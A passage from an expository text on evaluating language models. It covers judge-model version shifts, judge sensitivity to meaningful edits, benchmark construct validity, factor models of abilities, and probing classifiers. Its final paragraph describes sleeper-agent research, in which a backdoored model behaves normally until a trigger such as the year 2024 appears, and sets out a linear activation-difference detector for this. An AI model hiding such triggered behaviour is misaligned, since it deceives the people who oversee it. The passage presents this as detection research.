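Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, no better than GLM-5.1 alone. Other pairings improved by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the last, but the program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. Some of the improvement may have come from this rule rather than the debate, and the program kept no record of how often the rule applied.

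### When a new version replaces the old one

Developers often replace a judge with a newer version and expect it to be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this expectation with 14,882 judge calls. In most of them, old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine learning research proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness.

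The study treats a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z contains the judge's ratings of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score on the scale. A new version can differ from the old one in three ways:

- **Origin.** If only b changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient with every proposal, and their order stays the same.
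- **Direction.** If w changes, some proposals swap places. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty loses to one with 5 and 8 if the criteria count equally, but wins if soundness counts double.
- **Resolution.** If g becomes flatter, different proposals get the same score.

Nobody can observe z or w directly, so the researchers inferred the kind of change from its effects on the scores. A new version of the judge might also rate the proposals differently on the criteria, which could reorder them just as a change in the weights would.

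| New judge | Change in strictness, 48 test proposals | Change in strictness, larger pool | Gap between sound and flawed proposals, before → after | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 86% |

The changes in strictness and the gaps are in standard deviations, and a negative change means the new judge is more lenient. Only Gemma became stricter, and on the larger pool its change was small enough to be due to chance. Three models are too few to show whether newer judges are usually stricter or more lenient, but they do show that newer judges aren't always stricter.

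For Mistral, the average hides the main problem, which is that the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Its text therefore still reflected a difference in quality that its scores had lost. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same version's scores did not collapse when it graded code reviews, so the loss of resolution was specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

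Zhang and Yang also considered whether the new versions might simply know more. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal, but the gap between versions changed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had a similar effect. But another model had extracted the facts about the proposals, and they covered only about 5% of the problems that human reviewers found. Better evidence, chosen by experts, might still bring the versions closer.

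Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. Changing versions replaced more of the selection than rerunning the same version did: an extra 12% of it for Qwen, 35% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. For Qwen, most of the 37% turnover would probably have happened if the same version had been run again.

### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose having the old and new versions of a judge score a fixed set of anchors, to find out what has changed before relying on the new one. The anchors are examples from the judge's own field, some sound and some known to be flawed. The test takes about 200 calls and checks for the most serious problem first.

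| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Over half the anchors get one score, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Direction | The versions agree with each other about the order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of the anchors about which side of the pass mark they fall | Calibrate the scores using the anchors |

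The order matters because calibration only converts one scale into another. It can correct a uniform shift, but it can't recover differences between proposals that all got the same score, or undo a reordering. Gemma 4 was stricter than its predecessor with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, and a straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

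The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the fairest test is on other judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, so the rule's advice was to calibrate. On the larger pool the difference was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results for 33% of proposals. Calibration cut this to 19%. The rule's advice was the same for a switch between two DeepSeek models, but nobody checked the result on the larger pool. Neither case tested the advice to withhold a judge or rescore.

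The boundary between calibrating and rescoring is also less clear than the table suggests. Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's change as mainly a shift of origin. But across the larger pool, its two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, which is the warning sign that rescoring may be needed. An evaluator who only needs a stable average might accept calibration in this case, but one who is choosing the best proposals should rescore.

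### Changing the verdict when the content changes

Most tests of judges make an irrelevant change to an answer and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore add a second requirement: the verdict must change when an edit alters the property the judge is supposed to assess. They measure two probabilities:

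S = P(same verdict after an edit that preserves the property)

R = P(different verdict after an edit that changes it)

A good judge needs both S and R to be high. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 but R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit has R = 1 but S = 0.

The study examined judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if a claim says that a method may improve performance in this basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens its scope, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Reordering the clauses or changing the format should not change the verdict. Three people checked 478 edits without knowing their intended effect, and the researchers used 246 that changed the claim and 96 that preserved it.

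Seven judges graded the original and edited claims. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319, so the judges were very stable but missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of them, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Judges detected wider scope 38% of the time and greater strength 26% of the time.

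Other judges may be more sensitive than these figures suggest, since all seven were small or inexpensive models. A judge may also register a change without moving its grade past the cut-off. The value of S is probably too favourable, because Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that added padding or detail after the three annotators couldn't agree on whether such edits preserved a claim's meaning. Those edits make a claim longer, and length is one of the features most likely to sway a judge. Mistral-Small 3.2 had an R of 0.309, close to the average, but gave almost every research proposal the same score in Zhang and Yang's study, so a test of this kind needs repeating for each task.

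### Is agreement with people enough?

Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. This is the right test if the judge is meant to predict which answer people will prefer. If people prefer longer answers, for example, the judge should score longer answers higher. Agreement is a weaker defence when the score is supposed to measure something else, such as accuracy or sound reasoning.

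Chen and colleagues tested how well simple predictors could match the labels without understanding the answers. They trained the predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and the number of hedging words. Each predictor used these features from both answers in a pair to predict which one was labelled as better, a task where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface form |
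|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

The set labelled by human votes has the highest figure. Short character sequences can reveal parts of words, so the predictors may have used a little content as well as style. Even the much simpler rule of choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time on RewardBench, because its designers tried to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones.

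If surface features alone predict 67% of MT-Bench's votes, a judge's 67% agreement with those votes is no evidence that it responds to anything but style. Higher agreement is better evidence, but weaker than it appears. Suppose a judge agrees with 800 of 1,000 human votes, and surface features alone predict 674. The judge could agree with all 674 of those votes and only 126 of the other 326. Its agreement would then be 80% overall but 39% on the pairs where surface features predict the wrong vote, which is below chance. An evaluator can check for this by reporting agreement on those pairs separately.

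Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits what a judge's agreement with them can prove. On PandaLM, the best judge in the study by Yang and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.753 with people, compared with 0.920 among people, so a better judge could still score higher. On Judge's Verdict, the judge's agreement with people was 0.620, already higher than the 0.562 among people, so a further increase would be hard to interpret as better judgement.

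Agreement between a judge and people is some evidence of valid evaluation when it is well above what surface features can explain, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that high agreement is not evidence. Their own test also relies on people to decide which edits change a claim. But these annotators compared two nearly identical sentences and answered one specific question, so length and formatting had little chance to influence them. A judge's agreement with people on pairs like these is much stronger evidence that it responds to the intended property than its agreement with them about which of two whole answers is better.

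## Whether a test that separates models measures what it names

A test can reliably separate two models without measuring the ability it is named after. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, is supposed to test basic deduction. In one question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, along with several irrelevant facts, and has to answer what Emily is afraid of. The answer to every question in the task is a mouse, a cat, a wolf or a sheep.

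*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) sorts about a thousand of these questions into three groups according to which models tend to get them right. The animal that was the correct answer predicted a question's group almost perfectly, though it should not have mattered if only deductive skill separated the models. One group had all 240 questions with the answer "sheep", another had 326 of the 332 with "wolf", and the third had all the "mouse" questions and nearly all the "cat" ones. Some of the difference between models therefore seems to come from which animals they tend to name.

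A model that always answered "wolf" would score about 33% on these questions, and one that always answered "cat" would score about 22%. With this many questions, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 6.5 points or more between two such models, so it would easily separate them even though neither makes any deductions.

A question's discrimination is, in its simplest form, the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. Checking it may not reveal that a test fails to measure what it names, because a faulty question can show excellent discrimination if the rest of the test has the same fault.

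### How benchmark designers justify their claims

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to examine how well the designers had justified their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. From these, 29 experts chose the final 445 and recorded how each benchmark's designers defined what they were measuring, selected questions, scored answers and supported their conclusions.

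| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Require a structured answer format, at least in part | 21.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

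Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of ideas that researchers define differently, such as harmlessness. The figure of 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. All the shares are approximate, since two experts often classified the same paper differently. On 46 papers that were read twice, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024.

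Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, to illustrate their recommendations. Its designers present it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model also needs to understand the text and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. One remedy is to let the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and have the scoring program calculate the result, so that arithmetic slips don't affect the score.

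Bean and colleagues recommend similar checks for other benchmarks. Designers should test side skills, such as formatting and background knowledge, separately, and allow retries when a model gets only the format wrong. They should also check whether a model's errors depend on something other than the intended ability, as they depend on the animals in bAbI, and compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar abilities. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of primary school mathematics, but want a clearer argument before anyone interprets its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

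### Claims about tasks and claims about abilities

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. They apply the distinction to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Suppose a model does well on GPQA, and its developer claims that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This claim is about a criterion that GPQA measures almost exactly. The developer still has to show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds for other questions of the same kind. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is some evidence of coverage, although the questions may neglect some topics.

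If the developer claims instead that the model has a general ability to reason, a high GPQA score is not enough evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence in the original GPQA paper that its scores agree with those from other tests of reasoning. A high score might also come from specialised knowledge or memory. GPQA's designers tried to limit this problem by giving non-experts access to Google, but the time limit may have made the questions harder for people in ways unrelated to reasoning.

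As with Cronbach and Meehl's questionnaire, an evaluator who only wants to predict results on doctoral qualifying exams needs to show that GPQA scores predict them across many models. But she would need new evidence for every new use. A well-supported claim about reasoning would be more useful because it would also apply to tasks nobody has tested yet.

### Convergent and discriminant validity in numbers

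To support a claim about a construct, researchers often examine the correlations between tests with a latent factor model. This explains the scores on many tests by a few unobserved abilities, called factors:

x = Lf + e

For each language model, x is the list of its test scores, f is the list of its abilities, and e is the part of each score that is specific to one test, including noise. The matrix L contains the loadings, which set how strongly each score depends on each ability.

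Suppose an evaluator gives many models tests in algebra, geometry, history and geography. The algebra and history tests have loadings of 0.9 on the abilities behind them, and the geometry and geography tests have loadings of 0.8. If scores and abilities are measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the abilities behind them. In the middle column below, the algebra and geometry tests depend on mathematical ability, the other two depend on general knowledge, and these two abilities correlate at 0.3. In the last column, all four tests depend on the same ability.

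| Pair of tests | Correlation with two abilities | Correlation with one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| History and geography | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Algebra and history | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Algebra and geography | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Geometry and history | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Geometry and geography | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.72 in both columns, which is the convergent evidence. The last four rows contain the discriminant evidence. With two abilities, algebra correlates much more strongly with geometry than with history or geography. With one ability, algebra correlates most strongly with history, and the evaluator has no reason to call the shared ability mathematical.

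Real benchmark scores often look more like the last column. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. If that factor is the only thing the benchmarks share, any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more, even when their titles name different abilities.

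Kearns found a similar but less uniform pattern in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and one about who is telling the truth, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling the properties of objects in a list. Most of the tasks therefore overlap heavily in what they measure, though they don't all measure the same thing.

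There is also some evidence that a single benchmark can measure distinct abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds four factors in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. These seem to follow the kind of thinking a question requires more than its subject. Scores on questions from the factor labelled quantitative modelling correlated with scores on GPQA and an olympiad mathematics benchmark, and the correlations were weaker for the factors labelled recall and conceptual understanding. The researchers expected this pattern, but they chose the labels with GPT-5's help after seeing the questions, and they treat the result as descriptive.

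### Separating ability from size

A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger language models usually do better on most tasks, so even tests of unrelated abilities can correlate.

Ordinary latent factor models do not account for the size of the models being tested, and Kearns argues that their most general factor is often a proxy for it. Scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it, have a different weakness. One recent version summarises benchmark scores by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. This method has no term for errors specific to one test, so a quirk in one benchmark's format can distort the estimates of ability.

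Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and test-specific error:

f = w log n + u

x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters in the language model, w sets how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part of ability that size does not explain. The scores x′ are adjusted for guessing and transformed so that the original scores can follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

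Kearns fitted several five-factor versions of the model to BIG-Bench Hard scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which evaluated thousands of open models until it closed in March 2025. The table shows how much of the tasks' shared variation the largest factors explained.

| Version | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 72%, 16% |
| Scores transformed, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
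| Scores transformed, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including model size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. But the factor had already disappeared when the scores were transformed, and adding size hardly changed the factors' shares of the variance. Those shares also depend on the choice of factors, since several different sets can usually describe the same correlations equally well.

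A simpler calculation in the thesis is better evidence that size matters. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from scale, since models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much training they received.

Including size in the structured model improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. The structured model's first factor is strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. This is a plausible set of abilities, but Kearns interpreted the factors after fitting them and did not test a theory chosen in advance.

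Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict performance on a new task. He left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of results on the missing task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Comparing the published errors task by task is a more sensitive test, but the difference is still not significant (p is about 0.18). One task, on ordering events in time, accounts for about 70% of the average improvement over principal components.

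The large number of models may also make the results look more secure than they are, because many models on the leaderboard are closely related. Kearns describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns removed only models with missing results. The structured model is a reasonable way to separate size from ability, but it has not yet been shown to be better than the alternatives.

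### What would count as evidence of reasoning

Even if a factor is distinct and predicts new scores, the statistics don't show whether "reasoning" is the right name for it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three philosophical accounts of what would justify the name.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the models and differences in reasoning cause the differences in their scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too demanding for language models at present. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning.

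The inferential account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, focuses on the conclusions people draw from a score. Suppose a company wants to use a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms. It would need evidence that the test questions represent a wider range of reasoning problems, that success on those problems carries over to tax forms, and that using the score this way has acceptable consequences. The company would not have to show that reasoning is a real property of the model. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in deciding what reasoning is.

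He prefers the nomological account from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, which is the set of relations it is expected to have with other constructs and with observable things. A score counts as evidence of reasoning if it correlates with measures the theory links to reasoning and not with measures the theory treats as separate. This account gives "reasoning" a definite meaning that data can contradict, without claiming that reasoning exists as a property inside the model.

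Freiesleben describes how a designer could apply the account in four steps:

1. Define the network. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In his example, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence and solving syllogisms, and should go with good working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. The designer checks that its questions represent the task, that its scores agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task, and that they predict any practical outcome of interest.
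3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, then compare this with scores for working memory and emotional intelligence across many models.
4. If the correlations do not match the network, revise either the benchmarks or the network. The data alone cannot show which is wrong, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

He also argues that this programme is more practical for language models than for people. Psychologists can give the same volunteers only a limited number of tests, but it is easy to run a model on another benchmark.

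The choice of a human theory is harder to defend. Freiesleben wants the technical meaning of "reasoning" to stay close to its ordinary meaning, though he accepts that the network for language models may differ. Kearns objects that human abilities do not follow scaling laws, so theories of them cannot simply be transferred to language models. Ilić and Gignac had already tried to sort leaderboard tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but could not get an acceptable fit.

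The best reply to Freiesleben comes from the causal account. A network only sets conditions on correlations, which can have many causes. Borsboom and his colleagues write, in a passage Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." If reasoning and emotional intelligence each correlated at 0.7 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.49, and good tests of the two would fail the check in step 3. Poor tests could also pass it, since tests of reasoning and working memory might correlate as the theory predicts only because both require the same answer format.

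Freiesleben answers that if reasoning causes the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least necessary. Freiesleben adds that if no such cause exists, a match still gives people some justification for describing models in human terms. But the example of size weakens the first claim, because a match is necessary only after the designer has accounted for other causes of correlation.

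Causal evidence is also easier to get than Freiesleben's discussion suggests, because evaluators can experiment by changing the questions without first finding a mechanism inside the model. In the bAbI puzzle, an evaluator could change "wolves are afraid of mice" to "wolves are afraid of cats" and nothing else. A model that uses the stated facts should change its answer from "mouse" to "cat", while one that favours a particular animal would give the same answer both times. Many such pairs would show whether the answers depend on the facts, which correlations between models cannot establish.

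Passing this test would not prove that a model reasons in general, because it rules out only one other explanation. A nomological network would help the evaluator decide which other tasks a good reasoner should manage, and a developer who claims that a model can reason needs evidence from those tasks as well as from this test. The company with tax forms to fill in needs neither if it can test the models on a representative sample of its own forms.

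## What a probing classifier can and cannot detect

Changing one fact in the bAbI puzzle tests whether a model's answer depends on that fact. A researcher can also look for the fact inside the model by training a probe to predict from the activations whether the wolves in the story are afraid of mice or cats. If the probe classifies new stories correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the difference, but this does not prove that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the activations may still encode the fact in a form this kind of probe cannot detect.

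### Training a linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, a common linear probe is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and p is the probability of "yes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the general form ŷ = g(Wh + b), which also covers properties with more than two values.

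In the simplest kind of training, the weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every input. The program then goes through the labelled examples and adjusts the weights after each one:

change in w = η(y − p)h

The label y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and η sets the size of the step. If an example has activations (2, 1) and the label "yes", and η is 0.1, the first step changes the weights to (0.1, 0.05) and the constant to 0.05, which raises p for this example from 0.50 to 0.57. The program repeats such steps until the weights settle, without changing the language model.

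Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*. They save the activations at the last token of each prompt and train a separate probe for every layer. They choose how strongly to penalise large weights by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the training examples and checking the result on the remaining fifth. They then test the probe on examples not used in training.

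The last step is essential because even a linear probe can memorise. A probe that reads 4,096 activations, a typical number for a model with 8 billion parameters, can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples.

### Four points that no line can separate

A probe can mislead in two opposite ways. A powerful probe may itself compute a property from other information in the activations, and a simple probe may miss a property that the activations encode in a complicated way.

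Suppose Cedar has to multiply two numbers, and two of its activations, x₁ and x₂, record their signs. The product is negative when exactly one of the numbers is negative, a pattern known as exclusive-or.

| x₁ (1 if the first factor is negative) | x₂ (1 if the second factor is negative) | Is the product negative? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

A linear probe has to give the "yes" rows a score above zero and the "no" rows a score below zero:

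w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0

b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights satisfy both. On a graph, the two "yes" points are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. The best line gets three of the four points right. Logistic regression does even worse if the four cases are equally common, because their effects on the weights cancel out and p stays at 0.5.

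A nonlinear probe with just two hidden units gets all four right:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = u₁ − 2u₂

The scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases. But Cedar may never have computed the sign of the product. Its activations recorded only the signs of the factors, and the probe combined them. A researcher using the linear probe would miss that the activations determine the sign of the product, but if she used the nonlinear probe, she might conclude that Cedar had combined the signs itself.

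In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) found a case of information that a linear probe mostly missed. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to divide in a number system that wraps round after 96, as a clock does after 12. They replaced its usual linear output stage with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

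### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In the main experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

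Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising, although its low selectivity does not prove that it did. Its accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was almost as accurate and much more selective, which is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from ELMo's activations.

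The second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4% on the same tasks. The 3.3 points that the probe with the hidden layer gained on the real task may therefore come from the probe itself rather than from additional information in ELMo.

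Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because probes can identify the word itself more easily from that layer.

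Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. This may explain conflicting results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks differ too much from real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same random tag every time, so the best approach is pure memorisation. Such a control therefore does not show whether a probe could learn a rule that depends on context. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to properties of whole sentences.

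More recent controls test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

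The same idea would improve the probe that predicts whether Cedar's product has five digits or more. That probe might only be detecting the length of the question. A three-digit number times a two-digit number gives a product of four or five digits, so if the developer tests the probe only on such questions, it can't predict the answer from their length.

### How easily a probe can extract a property

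Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Calling a property "present" then means very little, so it is more useful to measure how easily a probe can extract it.

One such measure, which Belinkov attributes to Voita and Titov, is minimum description length. Suppose two researchers both have the activations for 1,000 inputs, but only one has the yes-or-no labels and must send them to the other. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next one. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

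If the probe goes from guessing to giving every correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, the total code length is about 237 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the code length is about 576 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same. Code length therefore reflects both accuracy and the amount of data needed.

Training a probe on less data can also make it more selective. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes needed fewer examples to learn real parts of speech than to learn random tags, so a smaller training set reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy. This worked less well for grammatical dependencies, because the probes' accuracy on the real task also fell.

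Geometric methods avoid training a classifier. Some researchers infer grammatical structure from the distances between the activations for different words. Saurez and colleagues take the activations for a word such as "France", subtract the average for all the countries in the test, and use the result as that country's direction. They match a phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the country whose direction is closest to that of the phrase's activations.

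In Llama 3 8B, this method picked the correct country out of five 83% of the time. That was the result for the best of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, so a typical head would do worse. The method can't memorise labels because it has no weights to store them in, but it can still miss information that is in another form. Its 38% on the same task in GPT-2 Small therefore does not prove that the smaller model lacked the information.

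### What a failed probe leaves open

A fixed probe always gives the same reading for the same activations, so different readings prove that the activations differ. By Mahran's argument, equal readings prove equal activations only if the probe never merges two states that the model can produce. A linear probe with a single score merges a great many. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two inputs, it gives equal readings whenever

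w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

With 4,096 activations, two states can differ in 4,095 independent directions without changing the reading at all.

Different readings also do not show by themselves what the difference is about, because almost any two prompts produce different activations. To claim that the difference concerns truth, or the size of a product, a researcher needs high accuracy on new examples and controls for the obvious shortcuts.

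Belinkov quotes early papers that took low probe accuracy to mean that a property was absent, or at least not encoded in a useful way. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probes. Low accuracy shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, could not recover the property from this layer and token. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, such as an exclusive-or of two features.

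A probe's failure to find a property is stronger evidence of absence if the probe would probably have found the property had it been there. A researcher can check this by testing whether the same probe, with the same number of examples, finds a similar property that she knows is present. She can also try other layers, more data and small nonlinear probes. If all of these fail, she has good reason to think the property is absent, though not proof.

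### Why linear probes often succeed

The best defence of linear probes is that much of a transformer reads its own activations in the same way. To choose the next token, for instance, the network gives each candidate a score that is a weighted sum of the final activations. Suppose a later component multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and some weights φ recover a feature from the result. Then

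φ · (Wh) = (Wᵀφ) · h

The weights Wᵀφ therefore read the feature directly from the activations, as a linear probe does, and they are the same in every context. Saurez and colleagues conclude that whenever a transformer passes a feature through a linear interface of this kind, it can be read linearly.

This makes a linear probe's failure more informative. If no linear probe can recover the sign of Cedar's product at some layer, even with plenty of data, no later component can read that sign from the layer through a linear interface alone. But transformers also have nonlinear stages, and the next one could combine the signs of the two factors as the small nonlinear probe did.

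The argument also assumes that a linear interface can decode the feature, so it does not show that all important features can be decoded this way. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in nonlinear ways, such as to decide which earlier tokens to read, may not fit the pattern.

The right probe depends on the purpose. A linear probe suits a researcher who wants to know what a model can read directly from a layer. Someone checking whether activations leak private information should instead use the strongest probe available, since an attacker could do the same.

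### Presence and use

A property may have no effect on a model's answers even if a linear probe finds it easily. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the models' task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Sometimes a probe only needs to detect that information is present. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. Researchers separately averaged the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They subtracted one average from the other and used the resulting direction as a detector. It ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones over 99% of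 the time, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

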